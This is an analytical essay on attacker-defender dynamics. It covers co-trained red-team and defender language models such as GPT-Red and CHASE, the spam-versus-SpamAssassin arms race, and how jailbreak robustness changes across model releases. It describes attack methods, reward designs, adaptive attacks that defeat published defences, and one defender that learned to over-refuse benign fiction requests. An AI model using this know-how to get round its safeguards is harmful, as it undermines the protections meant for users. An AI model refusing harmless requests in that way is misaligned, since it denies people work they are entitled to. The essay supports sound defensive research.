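In an invented example, attack success at five successive points is 60, 20, 55, 20 and 50 per cent, while robustness to the fixed set is 30, 45, 55, 65 and 70 per cent. Plotted against each other, these numbers form a zigzag that keeps moving towards higher robustness, whereas a predator-prey cycle would form a closed loop. The success rate recovers because a new strategy replaces the old one, but a cycle would require an old strategy to work again.

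Wallace and colleagues also ran part of a cross-generation test, in which saved attackers faced earlier and later defenders. Early attackers did badly and later ones did better against nearly every defender, which is the pattern of escalation.

The test could still miss the return of an individual strategy. A late attacker can try tricks that early attackers used and check which of them work before submitting anything. If a defender had lost its resistance to one of these tricks, the attacker would appear to have become stronger. A stricter test would be to save the text of successful attacks from every stage and replay it unchanged against all later defenders.

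OpenAI's results from replaying fixed attacks also fit escalation. Attacks from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. When OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for a public contest in late 2025, none worked on GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time of the paper. The grader counted one success, but a human check found this was a mistake. Early in training, GPT-Red used blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, and later it wrote text that imitated the defender's reasoning.

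### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI has trained its models against predecessors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and used GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6. It then had GPT-Red attack each release from GPT-5.3 onwards in scenarios from the 2025 contest, none of which were part of the training. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less often with each release.

| OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
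| Human attacks from the contest | None succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |

The wide range in the third row partly reflects a deliberately difficult test. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out all coding-agent tasks and one dataset from each main area of use. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks made a score of 100 per cent impossible on some tests.

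The figure of under 4 per cent also depends on which model trained last. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 during the exercise, but its parameters stayed the same. In Go, the last defender lost once another attacker had trained against it. Training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and repeating the exercise would be closer to that last round in Go.

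The 4 per cent is also an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance, at least one of fifty would succeed 87 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since the model may resist every attack in some scenarios and be easy to fool in others. On the other hand, the exercise left out protections outside the model, which OpenAI thinks made the attacks more successful than they would be in practice.

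OpenAI ran all these tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try, and outsiders can look for these by attacking the released models. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks through images and attacks spread over several messages, so the results are stronger evidence about prompt injections in text than about these other attacks.

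### When attacks lose their variety

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders prevented this, especially when they were robust to different kinds of attack, because the attacker had to find each one's particular weakness. In one run with nine fixed defenders, Wallace and colleagues found that attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the other eight.

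Liu and colleagues measured a similar collapse. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks, because the defender kept learning to stop whatever worked.

Training the defender too does not always keep the attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained both sides with GRPO, but their attacker still ended up with only a few ways of framing its requests. They tried two methods that preserve randomness in the choice of individual words. One slightly increased the variety of attacks but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, since an attacker can keep changing its wording without changing its strategy.

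Their defender resisted most attacks in several collections, but 24 per cent of the attacks in an older collection, called DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), still succeeded. The loss of variety may explain this weakness. Attack success in training could fall to a low level because the attacker kept trying much the same thing, as with the repeated rings in Go.

### Three rounds of CHASE

A system from the University of New South Wales shows how much the definition of a successful attack matters. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacker without showing it any examples of jailbreaks. Its reward was

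(1 − r) × (s + c)/2 × I,

where r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise. The other terms lie between 0 and 1: s measures how specific the reply is, c how convincing it is, and I how well it fulfils the original request. Because the formula multiplies these terms, an attacker gains nothing by turning a harmful request into a harmless one that the defender will happily answer. With a sum, it could still collect part of the reward that way.

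After each round, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the defender, based on Llama 3.1, on the successful attacks. In the next round the attacker trained against the improved defender. They also tested each defender with five outside attack methods that had played no part in training:

| Round | Raw success of CHASE's attacker | Its quality-weighted score | Quality-weighted score of outside attacks |
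|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.115 |

Raw success is the share of attempts that the defender did not refuse. The quality-weighted score also accounts for how specific and convincing the replies were. By the third round, the attacker was winning on raw success. But on BeaverTails, one of the two collections of requests, the average quality of an unrefused reply had fallen from 94 to 16 per cent of the maximum, so the attacker was getting more replies, but they contained little of use.

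The average score fell slightly between round 2 and round 3, the last round, and nearly all of the drop came from BeaverTails. On JailbreakBench, the quality-weighted score hardly changed, from 0.311 to 0.306, while raw success rose from 0.55 to 0.70.

Three rounds are too few to establish that the game is converging, which is how Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the defender's shrinking improvements. The score for outside attacks fell by 0.110 and then by 0.047. If the falls kept shrinking by the same proportion, the score would level off at about 0.08. But the falls would also shrink if the score were nearing the low point of a cycle. The three scores fit a smooth eight-round cycle that has just reached its minimum, which would put the next score at about 0.16. There is no particular reason to believe in such a cycle, but only more rounds could rule it out.

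Over the three rounds, the defender did improve against methods it had never trained on. The choice of training attacks also mattered. When Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a defender on attacks from one of the outside methods, it resisted that method very well, but the average score across all five methods fell by 29 per cent, compared with 43 per cent after one round of CHASE.

The training also weakened one of the model's existing defences while it learned others. Before training, the model refused 92 per cent of JailbreakBench requests translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. It refused 77 per cent after the first round and 79 per cent after the third. Markasserithodi's group point out that its replies to the other requests contained little useful detail.

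After the first round, the model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44 per cent of 250 safe requests that resembled dangerous ones, and 8 per cent of the safe requests set in games or fiction. It had learned to treat fictional settings, which many jailbreaks use, as a sign of danger. Language models judged all these results, but the researchers compared one judge's ratings of 100 replies with their own and found good agreement.

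Tan and colleagues, from Peking University and the company Qiyuan Tech, ran more rounds and trained the judge along with the attacker and defender. Over ten rounds, the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks against their largest defender fell from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent, with some fluctuations. Ten rounds provide better evidence against a short cycle than three, but only for that fixed set of attacks.

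### Design choices and stability

The co-training papers differ in whether the two sides share a model, whether they learn at the same time, and whether their rewards are exact opposites. Theory suggests that all three choices should affect stability.

| Work | Models | Updates | Rewards | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, University of Washington | One shared | Together | Zero-sum, with extras for format and keeping the request's intent | Attacks stay varied |
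| Wen and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Two | Alternating | Zero-sum, with an extra for format | Settles |
| Paulus and colleagues, Meta | Two | Together | Separate | Steady with preference learning, unstable with GRPO |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft | Two | Alternating every ten steps | Opposite on attacks, with extras for each side | Fluctuates, then settles; attacks lose variety |

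Paulus and colleagues argue against zero-sum rewards because an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They reward their attacker only when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. This makes the attacks more useful for training. But because the game is no longer zero-sum, the conserved quantities behind neutral cycles and the guarantee that average play approaches an equilibrium no longer apply.

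Using separate models for attack and defence avoids making one set of parameters learn opposite goals. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe. Sharing one model between the two roles takes less memory, and Liu and colleagues made it work by scaling the rewards for each role separately.

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of sharing one model. The closest uses a GRPO version of AdvGame, which differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in having two models and separate rewards. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 15 per cent of the time against this version and 17 per cent against Self-RedTeam. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 22 and 41 per cent. The full AdvGame method reduced attack success to 5 per cent on HarmBench and 9 per cent on WildJailbreak, so much of its advantage came from other features, including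 a judge that compared two replies instead of scoring each one.

Each model in AdvGame produces its training examples using a running average of its recent parameters. Without this averaging, attack success on WildJailbreak was 49.5 per cent instead of 8.5 per cent. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging keeps the models from overreacting to recent changes. The benefit probably doesn't come from damping a cycle like the one in the game f = xy, where responding to an average of the opponent's recent positions adds a delay that widens the swings. If both players in that game average over a short time τ, the swings grow at a rate of about τ.

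Taking turns prevents the outward spiral in f = xy, but there is little evidence from language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared switching sides every ten steps with switching at every step, using three runs of each. Attack success on HarmBench averaged 4.9 and 6.0 per cent respectively, a gap no larger than the usual spread between runs. The models took turns in both versions, so the experiment does not show what happens when they learn simultaneously.

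GRPO does not always make training unstable. Paulus and colleagues saw large fluctuations and a decline in the defender's reward, but in the main Microsoft run the rewards fluctuated and then settled after about 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues also call all their shorter comparison runs stable, because the defender's helpfulness stayed high. Those runs lasted only 300 steps, and steady helpfulness does not show that robustness had stopped changing. Generative adversarial networks can enter limit cycles, but none of these teams tracked their models' parameters in a way that could reveal one.

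A defender can remain vulnerable to other attackers even after rewards settle. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 requests. The attackers improved at first, but after the defenders adapted, they found it increasingly hard to make progress. Wen's group call this an equilibrium. Yet when an outside method tried ten approaches to each request, spread over several messages, at least one worked for 85 per cent of requests, compared with 95 per cent before training. The attacker used in training had probably stopped finding new attacks, as some of the Go attackers did. Wen's group acknowledge that its success depends heavily on its initial training and its size.

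Starting with a weak attacker can produce a similar standstill. When Bullwinkel and colleagues began with neither model trained for its role, the defender dominated, because stopping poor attacks was easier than inventing good ones. They therefore trained the attacker on its own first, which made the final defender more robust on average.

Few of the papers test directly for forgetting. *DACE* (2026) proposes to limit it by mixing new attacks with old ones from an archive, chosen partly by how threatening they have been. This resembles the hall of fame in artificial evolution, except that the threat estimates for old attacks shrink over time. This saves effort on attacks that no longer matter, but an old attack could work again if the system stops checking it too soon.

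Each group evaluated its own defender, and the results can depend on who runs the evaluation. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of DAN attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 39 to 22 per cent. Paulus and colleagues measured 36 per cent both before and after training, and Wen and colleagues measured 33 per cent before and 32 after. The groups used different judges and may have tested different versions of the trained model, so the disagreement does not show that any of them made a mistake. But because results vary this much between evaluations, a difference of a few percentage points between these systems is weak evidence that one design is more stable than another.

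## Email spam and spam filters

Spammers have been adapting to filters for much longer than language models have trained against each other. Archives of spam and old versions of a popular filter survive, so researchers can run a cross-generation test on real attackers. Spammers kept replacing their tactics, and the filter lost some of its older defences. But there is no convincing case of spammers returning to an old tactic because the filter had stopped checking for it.

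### Six filters and twelve years of spam

SpamAssassin is a free filter that checks each message against hundreds of rules. One of them looks for misspellings of Viagra, such as "Viaggra". Every matching rule adds points to the message's score, and by default SpamAssassin treats a message as spam if the score passes 5. Its developers add and remove rules with each major release.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages sent between 1998 and February 2010. The messages came from Bruce Guenter's *SPAM Archive*, which he built by planting bait addresses for spammers to find. Guerra and colleagues switched off the rules that consult outside blacklists because they could not recover all the old lists.

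They first counted how often each message matched the rules new to each release. For every release except the last, matches peaked around the release date and then declined. The rules from the 2002 release stayed useful the longest.

They then applied each release's full set of rules and checked which release matched the most rules in each message. Except for the 2002 release, which had no earlier competitors, each release did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from 2007, was the best match for more than 65 per cent of spam from 2006 but less than 30 per cent from 2007.

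Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers notice when a release detects their tactics and then use those tactics less. The peaks alone don't establish this, because developers write rules for the spam they have just seen. A release would therefore fit that spam best even if spammers changed tactics for unrelated reasons. The collection also changed. According to Guenter, one trap that accepted mail for any address at its domain received more and more spam during 2006, until he switched it off. He says this was all duplicates of other spam, but duplicates would still have given some campaigns extra weight in the 2006 figures.

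Several generations of spam were present every year. In early 2010, the newest release was the best match for 60 per cent of messages, release 3.2.0 for more than 15 per cent, and each older release for about 10 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, perhaps because of ties. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers use old bulk-mailing software or still believe that the old tricks work.

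Finally, they sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases gave them a score above 5:

| When the group was most common | Share of all messages | Detected by 2002 release | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| 2002 to 2004 | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| From 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
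| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |

Weighted by group size, the share of messages detected rises from 30 per cent with the 2002 release to 87 per cent with the last one. The newest releases also detected spam from 2002 to 2004 better than the filters of those years did. For most of the archive, then, the filter's side looks like escalation. The figures probably make the later releases look better than they are, because most of the messages are recent. Guerra and colleagues also did not test genuine mail, so a filter that had only become more likely to label any message as spam would have appeared to improve.

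### Rules that the developers dropped

The filter's progress involved a lot of forgetting. Every new release removed between a quarter and just over half of the previous release's rules:

| Release | Year given by Guerra and colleagues | Rules | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
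| 3.2.0 | 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

According to *Rule Life Cycle*, Apache SpamAssassin's guide for developers, a new rule enters the active set if it performs well enough in tests on stored mail. Eventually it stops meeting the criteria, and if a rule in the core set scores badly for long enough, somebody deletes it. Under older criteria in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, a rule had to match more than 0.25 per cent of spam to enter the core set. A rule against a tactic that spammers have almost abandoned therefore looks useless, but deleting it could make the tactic work again. Bacteria can similarly lose their resistance to phages when those phages are absent.

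Some defences did disappear. The 2007 release detected a third of the spam that was common before 2002, and the 2009 release detected practically none. The two oldest releases caught about a fifth of the kind of spam that became more common from 2007, while the next three caught almost none of it. The test may have caused part of this loss, since later releases could have given their content rules fewer points because they relied more on blacklists.

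It is much harder to show that spammers took advantage. Guerra and colleagues noticed that release 3.2.0 again became the best match for a growing share of spam in 2010, and suspected that spammers had gone back to a tactic that 3.3.0 detected less well. The removal of 253 rules makes this plausible, but their 2010 data cover only January and February. The Apache SpamAssassin project, which develops the filter, says it released 3.3.0 on 27 January 2010, about seven months later than Guerra and colleagues assumed, so spammers would have had about a month to find and exploit the gap.

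A programming error is a simpler possible explanation. Versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 contained a faulty date rule that matched most mail dated 2010 or later, whether it was spam or not. The developers corrected the rule in 3.3.0. A message from January 2010 that matched four other rules in both releases would have matched a fifth in 3.2.0, making that version the winner. Guerra and colleagues found similar results when they compared scores instead of counting rules, but the faulty rule also added up to 3.6 points to the score. If they ran 3.2.0 with its original rules, this error could have produced the whole rise even if spammers had changed nothing.

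The developers also removed rules for other reasons. Apache SpamAssassin's release notes for 3.3.0 list rules that were redundant or that flagged too much genuine mail. Removing a redundant rule doesn't let more spam through, because another rule catches the same messages.

The kind of spam that was common before 2002 also increased slightly towards 2010. Guerra and colleagues think that an earlier release had driven it out and that the developers then dropped the rules against it, but they had no release from before 2002 to check this. A proper test would check whether tactics whose rules the developers removed came back more often than tactics whose rules they kept. The five updates removed 1,268 rules in all, which gives plenty of cases to study, but no such comparison has turned up.

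Guerra and colleagues recommend combining old and new filters, which would serve the same purpose as an archive of past opponents. They reason that a filter that adapts only to the newest spam may let through older kinds that other spammers still send. This applies even if spammers never return to a tactic they have abandoned.

### Extinction and coexistence

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb described two outcomes for a spam tactic. In extinction, its share of spam falls to zero or nearly zero. In coexistence, spammers keep using it through the end of the study, although filters can detect it. They used the label "complex" for tactics with mixed or highly variable histories.

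Guerra and colleagues compared how common spam tactics were before and after SpamAssassin had a rule against each one. Some tactics nearly disappeared, while others became more common. The share of spam with invalid Outlook message IDs fell from 23 to 1 per cent, and the share with subject lines in capitals fell from 13 to 1 per cent. But the share with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1 to 5 per cent. One possible reason is that a single rule rarely adds enough points to a message's spam score to block it, so a spammer may lose little by triggering it.

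The timing does not always support the view that filters cause spam techniques to die out. In 2003, spammers increasingly disguised their text with HTML, the code that formats web pages, and then slowly gave up the technique. Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline to rules that first appeared in SpamAssassin in 2004. But Pu and Webb dated the start of the decline to the end of 2003, so either earlier filters prompted it or spammers had another reason to stop.

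Pu and Webb did not publish the method they used to classify tactics. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), therefore wrote their own definitions and applied them to 169,274 spam messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. For each SpamAssassin rule, they calculated the share of each month's spam that matched it, then added up the month-to-month changes in that share. They classified a tactic as complex if the total exceeded a threshold.

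The researchers gave every other tactic points for each month: 10 if it appeared in 10 to 80 per cent of messages, 5 if it was rarer, 1 if it was more common, and −10 if it was absent. They divided the last month's points by 1, the previous month's by 4, the month before that by 9, and so on. They subtracted 1,000 points if the tactic was absent in the last month. They classed tactics with a positive total as coexistent and the rest as extinct.

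| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 rules (48%) | 316 rules (51%) |
| Coexistent | 64 rules (13%) | 197 rules (31%) |
| Complex | 195 rules (39%) | 111 rules (18%) |

Both studies put about half the rules in the extinct group, but two problems weaken this agreement as evidence. Irwin and Friedman used a newer release that contained only 383 of the earlier release's 795 rules, and their formula depends almost entirely on the last two months. A tactic absent for four years would count as coexistent if it then appeared in one message in each of those months, since its total would be about 2.5. A tactic that was common for four years but missing in the last month would count as extinct, as would one that never appeared.

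For the same reason, the counts can't show whether strategies cycle. A tactic that died out and came back would count as coexistent, complex or extinct, depending on the size of its swings and when the study ended. Irwin and Friedman suggest that every tactic eventually becomes extinct in its old form, as spammers alter it to escape the rule. If so, new forms would steadily replace old ones, and the old ones would not return.

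### How fast the mix changes

Terry Sullivan found that spam changed much more slowly than the phrase "arms race" suggests. In ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to a mailing list of anti-spam researchers, he reported long stable periods and occasional shifts across about 2,500 spam messages collected over two and a half years. Guerra and colleagues describe his later analysis, which condensed the SpamAssassin rules each message matched into two measures. One stayed constant over time and held 70 per cent of the original information, while the other changed and held only 16 per cent.

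Sullivan had only about 80 messages a month, and existing rules cannot detect a trick that nobody has written a rule for. Still, his result fits the larger archive studied by Guerra and colleagues, who suspect that tactics changed more slowly before 2002 than afterwards.

*A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) extended the record to 5.1 million messages from the same archive. The share of spam with web links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012, but two four-year gaps are too few to establish a cycle. The low points, in 2006 and 2011, were five years apart, and the first coincides with the flood of duplicates in Guenter's trap. The share with HTML pages peaked at uneven intervals, in 2003, 2007 and 2009.

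Wang and colleagues also had a program sort the messages into ten topics, such as medical products and account information. The leading topic changed eleven times. Only two topics, business news and free products, returned to the lead, compared with the four or five returns expected on average if each new leader had been chosen at random from the other nine topics. However, the program may have made returns less likely by forming topics around the vocabulary of particular years.

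In the master's thesis *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Bhuthegowda (2018) trained a separate filter on each year's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The filter trained on spam from 2000 was much less accurate on spam sent after 2001. Filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on almost every year, earlier or later, which suggests that much of the spam had stable features.

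That conclusion is uncertain because all the genuine mail came from one company, Enron, and most of it dated from 2000 and 2001. A filter could score well by learning to recognise Enron's mail, and the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs that a message was genuine. Japanese text encodings were among the strongest signs of spam, perhaps only because Enron's staff rarely used them.

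In a separate simulation, Bhuthegowda let a spammer who knew the filter's weights remove the words that most strongly indicated spam from each new batch, up to a fixed limit. The filter then trained on the altered messages before the next batch arrived. Filters trained on all the altered batches so far did best. This supports keeping old attacks in the training data, although the simulated spammer used the same method throughout and never tried to exploit a defence the filter had lost.

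No comparable test has turned up for spam written by language models in 2025 and 2026. These models can easily reword every message, which should weaken rules based on particular phrases more than rules that check links or how a message was sent. Somebody could run old filters on the new spam that Guenter's archive still receives, but the domain that attracted most of its messages lapsed in April 2018, and the compressed file for 2025 is 18 megabytes, compared with 260 for 2017.

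### Spam volumes and the equations

All this evidence concerns the mix of tactics, whereas the Lotka-Volterra equations describe population sizes. If spam is the prey and filtering the predator, better filtering should reduce the amount of spam, and filtering should peak a quarter of a cycle after spam does. But better filtering can also increase the amount of spam. Scientific American's *Spam*, an extract from a history of the subject, explains that spammers responded to filters by sending far more messages. A spammer who needs 100 messages to arrive must send 1,000 if the filter blocks 90 per cent of them, and 10,000 if it blocks 99 per cent.

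Spam volumes eventually fell. In *the rising tides of spam*, a blog post for the network company Cisco, Schultz describes record levels around 2010, then about five calm years, and then a new rise. He credits the fall to better filters and the shutdown of several large botnets. In 2015, spam made up less than half of all email for the first time in 12 years (Grooten, 2015, *Spam levels fall below 50% for the first time in 12 years*). This history is not enough to identify a cycle, because it contains only one long rise and fall, and the botnet shutdowns came from outside the contest between spammers and filters.

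Grooten describes a feedback like the one in the predator-prey equations. Filters mostly react to spam that has already gone out, so when spammers send less, their campaigns are more likely to escape notice. Filters would then weaken for lack of spam, much as predators starve for lack of prey. But Grooten and Schultz point out that lower volumes also free computing power to examine each message more closely, which would strengthen the filters.

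The amount of spam that reaches people's inboxes may rise and fall in shorter cycles. *Spam Cycles*, a help page for McMaster University's email users, describes "fairly regular cycles" in which spam increases as spammers learn to avoid the clues the filter looks for, then drops when the filter's rules are updated. The page gives no data. If the pattern is real, the update schedule may determine the timing of the cycles, and each rise could come from new tricks, as the rises in GPT-Red's success rate did.

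Microsoft's *If spam increases one week, what happens the following week?* uses data on total mail traffic from 2005 onwards. In a smooth cycle lasting several months, a week of growth would usually be followed by another, so successive weekly changes would have a strong positive correlation, reaching 0.99 for a perfectly smooth yearly cycle. Microsoft found a correlation of −0.22 between successive weekly changes and 0.03 between successive two-week changes. Random jumps could hide a gentle cycle in these figures, but a large and regular one should have been visible. None of these sources tracks both filter strength and spam volume, so nobody can use them to check for the lag that the equations predict.

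## Successive releases of language models and the attacks on them

The best-defended language models now resist nearly all the attacks that are public when the models are released. Researchers who design new attacks still get through, but breaking those models takes them hours, where it once took minutes. How long a gain in robustness lasts therefore depends on whether one measures resistance to known attacks, resistance to new ones, or the effort needed to find a new one. In most of the tests, researchers look for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer most forbidden questions in some field instead of just one.

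### Replaying known attacks

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to see how easily an attacker could get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI collected publicly available jailbreaks, added a few of its own and combined them into about 1,500 composite attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, while FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining old techniques made the test slightly harder than replaying them unchanged.

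Other tests of Fable 5 gave similar results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none, although each test was a single message. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the attacks that still succeeded adapted to the model's replies. OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it replayed GPT-Red's old attacks on successive GPT-5 models.

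Developers can also block a particular attack quickly. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By the end of the month, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new safeguard blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

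A regression would be an attack that failed on one release and worked on a later one from the same developer, but no clear case has turned up. The nearest evidence is a comparison between developers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, ran seven known attacks on both model families. The DeepSeek models were newer, but they resisted hand-written jailbreaks less well than GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek's defences were weaker from the start, rather than lost between releases, so an old attack could work again for someone who switched to a newer model from another company.

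When a replayed attack fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which defence stopped it. Newer models refuse more harmful requests on their own, so a filter in front of one may add no protection. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much defences add to a model's own refusals, using nine attacks on two small models. The benefit varied greatly with the model and the attack, and a model that reliably refused plain harmful requests could still be easy to jailbreak.

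### Twelve defences against new attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
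|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more; PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker is not meant to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80%; MELON 95% |

The MELON defence relied partly on secrecy, which helped a little. Attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

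A replay of old attacks can reveal little about how a model will withstand new ones, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks, a standard prompt injection never worked on this model, even without an added defence. An automated search allowed up to 800 attempts succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. Nasr and colleagues tried seven added defences on the model, and the search still succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the defence.

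Most of these defences also did little to increase the number of queries an attacker needed. The search took a median of 13 queries to find a working attack against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 14 and 46 with a defence added, depending on the defence. These medians leave out the cases where the search failed, so they understate the increase somewhat. PIGuard, the defence that required 46 queries, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

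Nasr and colleagues then compared the search with people, using a competition that drew over 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. This compares one run of the search with many people, usually a few hundred per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

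The competition also shows why the share of attempts that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. Nasr and colleagues ran each challenge on several models, with and without a defence. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. This is probably because people with different skill or practice made the submissions, not because the defences helped the attackers.

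Nasr and colleagues tested published defences mostly one at a time, whereas companies combine several layers. This has not made the leading models immune. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, though it was one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's composite attacks. As with the image defences that later attacks broke, withstanding old attacks is weak evidence that a model will withstand new ones.

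### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards by having experts attack them. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the time its experts needed shows some progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get reliable answers about biological misuse from the earlier system and more than 7 hours from the later one, roughly a fortyfold increase.

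Part of that increase reflects resistance to a known attack. On the first system, the expert found and exploited a public weakness, while on the second the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The Institute did not name the systems, so the increase may reflect a difference between two companies rather than one company's progress.

Protection varies just as much within a single period. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports jailbreak times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the Institute's team of attackers, attributes the gains to the effort companies put into safeguards. In the Institute's data, differences in capability account for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness, so more capable models are not automatically harder to break. A company that put less effort into protecting its next release could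 therefore lose much of its earlier gains.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier 7-hour result came from a biology test, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped.

### Tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published a longer series of tests on one kind of defence, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that monitor an exchange and block it if it seems to give dangerous help, for example with chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

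Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first test in which 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An updated version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. People attacking this version in a later contest found one universal jailbreak. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against these classifiers. Until then, more than 3,700 hours of human effort had produced only one full success.

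In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four successive designs. They paid people to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got at least six answers, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
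|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

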